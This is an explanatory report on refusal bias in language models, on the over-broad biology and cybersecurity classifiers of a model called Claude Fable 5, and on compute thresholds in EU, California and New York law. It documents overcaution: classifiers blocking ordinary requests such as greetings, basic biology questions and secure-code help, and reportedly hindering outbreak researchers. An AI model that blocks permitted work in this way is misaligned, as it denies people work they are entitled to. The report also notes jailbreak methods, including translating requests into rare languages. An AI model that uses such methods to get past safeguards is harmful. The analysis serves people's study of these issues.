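The model was therefore more likely to refuse to make an argument that the user probably disagreed with. A liberal student who wanted to practise the conservative side of a debate would have been refused more often than a conservative who already believed it. The model also treated football fans more like conservatives when their team's actual supporters were more conservative (a correlation of 0.42).

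Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused for some imaginary users and answered for others, so the high refusal rates don't describe ordinary use. They found that users' political views had no significant effect on refusals of restricted information. Imaginary users who were women or Asian American were refused such information more often, but this result is less certain. ChatGPT had written five biographies for each group, and when the researchers compared two sets of biographies for the same race, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between them. Some of the apparent effect of ethnicity or gender may therefore come from other details in the biographies. Refusals of political requests did not differ significantly between sets.

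Later work suggests that identity matters less than the choice of model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models with 15 identities, three tasks and nine wordings of the request. In the task with the most refusals, models had to say how offensive a certain kind of person would find a text. Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never did. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but two second-generation Gemma models refused much more than the first generation had.

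Averaged across models and tasks, refusal rates were 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person, about 8% for a transgender or Muslim person and 4.3% for a man. Physically disabled people were not among the five identities refused most or the five refused least. In a statistical comparison, the model mattered most, followed by the task, the identity and the wording. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of identity.

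The study doesn't directly measure how models treat Black or Muslim users, though. The models had to predict what a Black person would think, and declining to speak for a whole race is sometimes reasonable. The high refusal rate for White people also suggests that mentioning race at all triggers many of the refusals.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open-weight models to finish 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. Qwen 3 never refused. Compared with a White user, Gemma 3 failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for a Black user and 1.8 points less often for a Singaporean user.

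Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were open refusals. In the rest, the model failed to do the task in some other way, for example by requesting the full prompt. Haq and Saldías blame safety training, but when the prompt is an unfinished sentence, a request for the rest may just be a misinterpretation of the task. The Black user gets worse service in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause.

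### Dialect and language in recent models

In other versions, Haq and Saldías left out the stated identity and wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. Out of about 2,200 attempts in each version, Gemma avoided the task 630 times for a user who claimed to be Black, 95 times for a plain instruction in standard English, 116 times for the instruction in African American English, and 16 times for the one in Singlish. Most of the drop in failures therefore came from leaving out the stated identity, although Haq and Saldías call it a "dialect jailbreak". Singlish did produce fewer failures than standard English, but they tried only one wording in each dialect.

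*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found little difference in refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% of those in standard English. Its refusals mostly cited rules against profiling or judging people, so they weren't all clearly wrong. When shown both dialects together, it refused 11% of each, and two other models hardly refused at all. The large gaps that Sap and colleagues found in toxicity classifiers don't seem to appear in these chatbots' refusals, although neither recent study tested natural conversations with dialect speakers.

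Differences between languages can be larger. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave two commercial models 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity.

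Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals because the sentences were neutral, which is debatable since one pattern, "A [group] tends to...", invites a stereotype. The Swahili speakers weren't necessarily better off. On race and ethnicity, GPT-5.2 produced stereotypes in 51% of Swahili answers and 39% of English ones. Refusals may explain some of this gap, since a refusal doesn't contain a stereotype. The researchers also cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into less common languages got past GPT-4's safeguards nearly 80% of the time. Weak safety training in a language can therefore spare its speakers false refusals but also leave them less protected.

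Refusals are hard to measure in languages that the measuring software handles badly. In *AfriGuard* (2026), an existing multilingual refusal detector scored below 70 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed refusals and false alarms, while a new detector trained on African languages scored above 90. A study that used the older kind could report a difference in refusals between languages that is really due to the detector's errors.

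### Unequal protection from abuse

Refusal rates can also depend on which group a user asks a model to attack. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted 800 abusive requests from an existing dataset and varied only the target, using 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion and nationality. The three models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, generally refused more often when the target was transgender, Mexican, Jewish or Muslim, and less often when it was a man, an American or a Taoist. Among sexual orientations, all three refused least often when the target was heterosexual. GPT-4o's refusal rate did not differ significantly by gender.

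These requests should be refused, so the models fail the groups with low refusal rates. Refusing all of them would treat the targeted groups equally. But if the developer did this by training the model to react to more group names, members of those groups could find it harder to ask about themselves.

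## A deployed system observed: the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Campbell and colleagues had to collect requests from a student competition to find out whom language models turn away. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, users provided much of this information themselves. The safeguards blocked so many ordinary requests that complaints appeared within a day.

### Classifiers, margin and fallback

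Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners, and differs only in its safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead of Fable 5.

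Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the two models, adds that this depended on how people reached the model. In the web and mobile apps, the switch was automatic and users saw a notice about it. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback themselves. The report also found that the model itself very rarely over-refused on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, which suggests that the wrongful blocks came mainly from the classifiers.

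Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safety margin in the model's cybersecurity classifiers. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to search for security flaws. The safety margin consists of the other requests they block, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

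A wide margin catches more dangerous requests and also makes jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a safeguard, less effective. A jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the boundary only reaches the margin, where the answer is of little use to an attacker.

The company's evidence that the safeguards resisted attack is fairly strong. Outside testers competing for a reward spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. One external partner sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and it complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

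### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests if attacks are rare. Take a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These are invented numbers. The results are

harmful requests stopped: 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless requests blocked: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999.

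Only about 1% of the blocked requests are harmful, although the classifier is right about 99% of requests of either kind.

Let G be the average harm prevented by stopping one harmful request, and L the average loss from blocking one harmless request. The filter does more good than harm if

99 × G > 9,999 × L, or G > 101 × L.

Suppose that one harmful request in 100,000 would have led to an attack that killed 10,000 people. Then G is 0.1 lives, and the filter saves about ten lives, but 10,000 answers are lost. If most of those answers were to homework questions, few people would object.

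Falling back to a weaker model reduces both L and G. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to an honest user, L falls by 80%. But the attacker gets the weaker answer too, so G includes only the extra harm that the stronger model would have made possible. If the attacker could get the same help from another company's model, G is close to zero, and honest users lose the stronger model's answers with almost no reduction in harm.

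The width of the margin needs its own calculation. Suppose the developer widens it until the classifier catches all 100 harmful requests, and this raises the rate of false flags from 1% to 5%. The change stops one more harmful request and blocks another 39,996 harmless ones. Overall, the wider filter blocks about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one, an average far better than the result of the last step. With G at 0.1 lives, that step is justified only if the average lost answer matters less than 1/400,000 of a life. That may be true of a school question, but it is much less clear for a question from a laboratory working on a new drug.

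### How often the safeguards intervened

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Readers cannot derive a false refusal rate from this figure, because it includes both correct and mistaken blocks and because sessions vary in how many requests they contain. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK took it for a false-positive rate of about 5%, and reported far more false alarms in their own tests. Routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, often triggered the fallback.

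*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected measurements from independent testers.

| What the testers or the company counted | Share blocked or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Sessions with any fallback (Anthropic) | under 5% |
| Tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
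| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These figures can all be right, because the share of biology and security questions is very different in ordinary sessions and in the tests. The figure of nearly 100% is also consistent with Anthropic's statement that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

### What users complained about

In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, said that the safeguards treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work, although writing secure code is ordinary good practice for programmers. Another researcher complained that even a request for a code review set off the safeguards. Suiche suspected that the system looked for keywords. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems, but a trained classifier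 can also rely heavily on particular words.

Biology users had the same problem with simpler questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?", asked the day after the launch, was routed to the weaker model. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the word "cancer" had triggered a biosecurity flag, according to the news report *It blocked us at 'hello'*. That report also describes the filter intervening in a session where the user had typed only "hello!" and in another where a user wanted help with a security architect's résumé.

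These complaints can't show how common the mistakes were, and the mistakes need different remedies. The protein question fell inside a margin that Anthropic had chosen, but no sensible margin would include a greeting, so the "hello!" case looks like a plain fault.

A specialist at an AI security start-up defended the strict initial safeguards, telling TechCrunch that it was better to catch too many people at a release like this and relax the rules later. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of blocked biology questions was sometimes comically broad, but he still thought Fable 5 was clearly the best model.

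### The hantavirus outbreak

In a more serious case, Claude's restrictions reportedly blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. They were working with information about a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* attributes the report to a Wall Street Journal investigation into chatbots and biological weapons, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July 2026. Digital Trends gives a similar account to The Next Web's, but neither says which Claude model the researchers were using, how many of them were affected or whether the response to the outbreak suffered.

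The dates suggest it was not Fable 5. On 11 May, four weeks before Fable 5 came out, Axios' *Hantavirus response stokes questions about CDC* (2026) reported that the CDC had begun to evacuate 17 Americans from a cruise ship struck by the virus. By late June, AJMC, a managed health care publication, described the acute risk in the United States as past. Fable 5 had been available for only three days that month.

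Anthropic says its previous classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. In an online discussion from May, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, one user reported that Claude would discuss the virus but flagged the chat as soon as the user asked about developing a vaccine. If an earlier model was responsible, the case counts against narrow filters too. A narrow filter is most likely to block the people who work closest to the danger, including those trying to stop an outbreak.

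The Journal's investigation also found the opposite error. According to Digital Trends, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and experts judged some of its answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI's executives had been reluctant to make their models refuse many biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

### What the safeguards did to independent testing

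Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the safeguards had blocked, the combined score was 93.18%, which ranked second among all models. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

The difference of 37.62 percentage points is the share of all the questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of an academic science test. Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, but it was a good substitute on these questions. A person using the app would have got the combined score because the fallback there was automatic, while a developer who had not set one up would have got the lower score.

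Opus 4.8 may be a worse substitute on longer work. In Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it carried out alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of this gap.

By contrast, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A buyer could not have learned from that change that the model was useless for biology.

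Testers also had trouble finding out which model they were testing. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs and sort the results. A careless tester could have published results that attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. Testers also couldn't count on repeating a result, because Anthropic can change a classifier at any time without changing the model. Within days of the launch, for example, the question "What is protein?" had begun to get a normal answer.

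The safeguards also reduced privacy. Anthropic required all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days, even for business customers, to help it detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with puzzles it keeps secret, still declined to run its verified test because that would have placed the puzzles on Anthropic's servers. As a result, the public lost an independent measurement of the model's abstract reasoning.

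The case for the filter rests on what the model can do without it. Most outsiders could not test this, since Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Anthropic commissioned biological tests from the consulting firm Deloitte, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking skills, but other researchers could not repeat this work.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Unlike the other safeguards, one would make Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the original system card described this safeguard, which applied when the system detected a request about building frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

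The company said it feared that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. The safeguards targeted specialised tasks, such as designing AI chips or the systems that spread a training run across many machines, and the company expected most AI research to be unaffected.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that AI researchers working on cancer or Alzheimer's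 disease would also get worse help. The limits were not supposed to affect such work, but nobody outside the company could have checked whether they did.

Because the limits were secret, the damage extended beyond the 0.03% of traffic they affected. A user who is openly refused loses one answer, but users who know that some answers are deliberately weakened have reason to doubt any poor answer about AI research, because they can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. A scientist comparing Fable 5 with other models could publish a wrong result without ever learning that the model's answers had been weakened. According to Understanding AI, critics feared that the limits would keep academics from testing the model or using it for public-interest research.

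Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and a half. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology and its admission that "we made the wrong tradeoff." From then on, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did.

In the quoted statement, the company also explains why it had wanted secrecy. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard until they find a gap, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Making a safeguard visible can therefore make it less precise, and the company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether.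 The change ended the deception but did not address Howard's complaint that one competitor decides who may use its model to compete.

### The company's case for a broad filter

Anthropic's defence of the biology filter starts with how large the harm could be. Its system card reports an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. With Mythos 5's help, two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

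With only six teams, some of this could be luck, and the exercise was about defending a crop. Every team had the model, so there was no direct comparison with teams working without AI. Given these limits, Anthropic cautiously concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the world's leading specialists in developing new biological weapons, but could probably speed up well-resourced teams of experts. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

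Besides live vaccines, Anthropic gives captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of how hard it is to separate good uses from bad ones. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure collapse. A filter that blocked every question about such toxins would have hindered their work.

The company also argues that the realistic alternative was to delay Fable 5 for "weeks or months" while it researched a more precise classifier, which would have kept the model from everyone, including programmers and lawyers with no interest in biology. The improved filter arrived 59 days after the launch, which is consistent with that estimate but leaves open whether Anthropic could have finished it before the launch by starting sooner. An early release also suited the company commercially, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

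Biology users could still use Opus 4.8, so most were no worse off than they had been in May or would have been if the release had been delayed. But they went without the help of a much better model, which a precise filter would have let them use. Comparing the launch with a delayed release is the fairer test of the decision to launch, while comparing it with a release that had a precise filter shows the harm the blunt filter did for as long as it stayed in place.

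The weakest part of the defence is that the filter fits the threat poorly. Anthropic worried most about well-resourced attackers, who hardly need help with symptoms or school biology. It blocked questions on these topics because its classifier could not yet reliably separate them from dangerous ones. Nor can a classifier stop an attacker from stealing the model's weights, and the system card says that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting at the unfiltered model by this or other means.

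Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a later case in which a researcher asked Claude for help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Such work is dual-use because it can also help scientists develop vaccines. Anthropic blocked the request, then discovered that the researchers were using a service that automatically sent rejected prompts to another company's model, so the block prevented little if that model answered.

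### The August revision and later versions

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then used the rules to produce new training data. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

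If the 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks on typical traffic, at least 85% of the requests that the original filter blocked at launch were ones Anthropic now considers safe enough for Fable 5 to answer. But *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, describes the same improvement as 85% fewer blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, the figure covers only the easiest cases. Anthropic also says the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research content but gives no rate, so readers can't tell whether blocking fewer harmless requests also meant missing more of the dangerous ones.

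The main beneficiaries were patients, students, and doctors who wanted help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The cybersecurity safeguards took longer to improve. Anthropic said that a classifier it added in July, after the US government had briefly restricted the model, flagged harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable 5.1 then reduced interventions per Claude Code session by about 60%. Part of this reduction came from a policy change rather than better detection, since Anthropic now allowed the model to look for security flaws in software. It still redirected requests to write exploits or to test a system by breaking into it. Anthropic also relaxed the storage rule so that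 eligible business customers could use Fable 5.1 without the company keeping their data.

Anthropic still releases two versions of one model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the general public gets the version with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted one.

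## Compute thresholds: counts and simulations of who is caught

A compute threshold is a number in a published law, so anyone who knows how a developer trained a model can work out whether the threshold applies. Researchers can therefore count the models above a threshold, forecast how many more will exceed it, and simulate what a lower threshold would cover. By contrast, Anthropic decides which requests its filters block, and outsiders learn about the results from complaints and the company's own figures.

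### Estimating training compute

For a language model, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, another name for weights, and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which software divides the training text. For each token, the chips perform about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict what comes next. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six.

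Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released later that year, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

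The two models had similar abilities, but the first used almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of it. An official who mistakenly put all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

Under the EU's presumption, the extra duties would apply to a model like Meta's but not to one like DeepSeek's. The rule would then fall short of its safety goal, because a model that could do about as much harm escapes scrutiny. It would also have a small side effect on competition, because only one of the two rivals has to pay for compliance. The European Commission could correct both problems by using its power to classify the smaller model as a systemic risk too.

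A second way to estimate compute is from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 of them would take about 13 weeks to reach 10^25. When a developer publishes neither kind of detail, the research organisation Epoch AI infers the figure from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates are accurate enough to follow a trend, but they can't show which side of the threshold a model is on if it is close.

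Lawmakers also have to decide which computation to include. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pre-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute and developers repeat it for many versions of a model. They wrote before companies began to use large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which weakens the first reason. They also cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times.

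### The thresholds now in law

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Heaviest duties only above $500 million a year | Heaviest duties only above $500 million a year |
| Timing | Duties began in August 2025 | Signed in September 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A developer above the European threshold must notify the Commission, in addition to its testing, security and reporting duties. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the developer can contest its model's classification as a systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), developers of all general-purpose models, including those below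 the threshold, must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

California's law imposes four main duties on certain developers, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. The law targets a much narrower risk than European rules do. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

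New York uses the same compute threshold and revenue test, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* points out. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, all developers above 10^26 must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a detailed safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. They must normally report every three months on the dangers of using their own models internally. The fines apply only to these large developers, and are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

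Older accounts of the New York law describe a test that the legislature later rewrote. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) contains the amended version and gives its start date as January 2027.

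The amended law leaves out many companies that a broader law could have harmed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law doesn't cover firms that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. A developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, which seems to exclude a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's large model. Accredited universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research on AI.

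### How many models the thresholds will catch

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast the total number of models above each threshold. The ranges in the table are their 90% prediction intervals.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
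| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They didn't extend a line through past counts. They forecast how much computation the industry would have and then divided it among models.

1. The total compute for AI grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4 and the 6.3 that they measured for 2017 to 2023, with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. Developers use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
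3. The year's largest model takes a share of this training compute, usually between 5% and 50%.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90% of the training compute, and those in the next tenfold band about 9%, as in past years.
5. A program draws models at random until it has used up each band's compute, then counts those above each threshold. It repeats this 1,000 times with different growth rates and shares.

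Suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP to train a year's models, and the largest uses a fifth of that, or 2 × 10^26. Models at least a tenth that size then use about 9 × 10^26 in total. If they average 8 × 10^25, there are about eleven of them, and all of them exceed the European threshold.

Over time, a fixed threshold covers models that are further and further behind the largest ones. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest to stay at 14 to 16 a year. But their median estimate of the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises by 48 in 2028, so about two-thirds of the models added that year would have used less than a tenth of the largest model's compute.

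Whether this is a side effect depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it is ahead of everyone's defences, the duties will increasingly fall on developers who pose little threat. But if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can help someone make a weapon, it remains dangerous after another company trains a bigger one.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and all the real counts fell within its ranges. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same period. The end of 2024 is a better test. The method gave 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had counted 24, but Kumar and Manning had set the size of the year's largest model from the records.

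Reports of the current number disagree partly because Epoch AI keeps updating its count. Kumar and Manning quote its April 2025 figure of 30 models above 10^25 and cite two above 10^26. Epoch AI's list has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. This count is so close to 30 that the list probably dates from soon after April 2025, which is too early to test the forecast for the end of 2026.

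Epoch AI has also projected how many models will exceed the higher threshold, 10^26. The first in its data to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is 24, so the two forecasts roughly agree, but both extrapolate from Epoch AI's data and could share its errors. The data include only notable models, such as those widely used or expensive to train, so both forecasts probably miss some smaller models.

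None of these numbers is a count of models with legal duties. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, and image generators may not count as general-purpose, but a company that modifies someone else's model may acquire duties. The forecasts also count models, not companies. If ten large companies train most of the 165 models, the threshold will do little harm to competition, but the harm could be much greater if a hundred small companies do.

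### What a much lower threshold would catch

Many harmful uses of AI don't need a large model. In *Small models, big threats*, the RAND researcher Puri (2026) examined what would happen if officials tried to stop such uses by restricting compute. The small models in the paper have fewer than 30 billion parameters. By the formula above, a model that small would need more than 55 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold.

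Small models are improving quickly. Puri analyzed test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some of these models to the tests.

Puri then estimated the computation needed for four harmful campaigns, based mostly on real cases.

- Fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees, after a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti Networks more than $46 million.
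- Between 50,000 and 100,000 social media posts, after a network of automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum.
- Between 75,000 and 150,000 fake nude images, after the DeepNude app of 2019.
- A telephone fraud with a cloned voice, in which the system has to answer the victim within one or two seconds.

To get the estimates, Puri ran small text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and measured how much computation each kind of output took. Puri then ran a simulation that varied the size of the models and the number and length of the outputs, and widened the results tenfold in each direction to allow for missing steps and more efficient methods. A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the highest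 estimates.

For comparison, Puri estimated the computation in five ordinary workloads.

| Workload | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Training an advertising recommendation system once | 10^6 to 10^7 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^5 to 10^6 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 10^2 to 10^3 |
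| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 10^2 |

Puri concludes that all these workloads need more computation than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt legitimate research and business.

The first part of this conclusion doesn't follow from the published figures. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The smallest version of the social media campaign has 50,000 posts of 50 tokens and a model with 2 billion parameters:

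50,000 × 50 × 2 × (2 × 10^9) = 10^16 operations,

or 10^4 trillion. The largest version takes about 6 × 10^5 trillion. The call centre and the email screening therefore need less than the campaign, not more. Puri's email figure also seems to contain a slip, because 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each would receive 10 million tokens, and the calculation uses 800,000. With the higher number, email screening needs about as much computation as the smallest version of the campaign.

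The second part still holds for the larger workloads. A limit of 10^4 trillion operations, low enough to block even the smallest version, would also block the protein research and the recommendation system, and probably the car. By Puri's estimate, the computation in the protein experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content, so nobody could tell from the amount of computation alone whether it was used for science or propaganda.

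Puri's limit would apply to the use of models, while the European and American thresholds apply to training. All three laws leave small models almost untouched, which is a failure only if the laws are meant to prevent ordinary fraud and propaganda. California's and New York's are clearly meant to prevent larger disasters. Disrupting research and business would be a true side effect of Puri's limit, but it is hypothetical, since none of the three laws sets a limit anywhere near that low.

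The simulation also does not establish how much harm the campaigns would do. Puri cites a study in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, but accepts that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out all the campaigns. Computation may not be the main obstacle. In the email case, the attacker already has access to the company's accounts, and getting that access is probably the hardest step. Puri also grants that compute limits can help where harm grows with computation, as with mass surveillance or drone swarms.

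### Is training compute a good sign of risk?

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a cheap first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and a cloud company can verify the figure without seeing the model's design. They argue that a threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute without improving the method gets a weaker model. Measurements of dangerous abilities would be a better guide to risk, but they come only after training, too late to require precautions during training.

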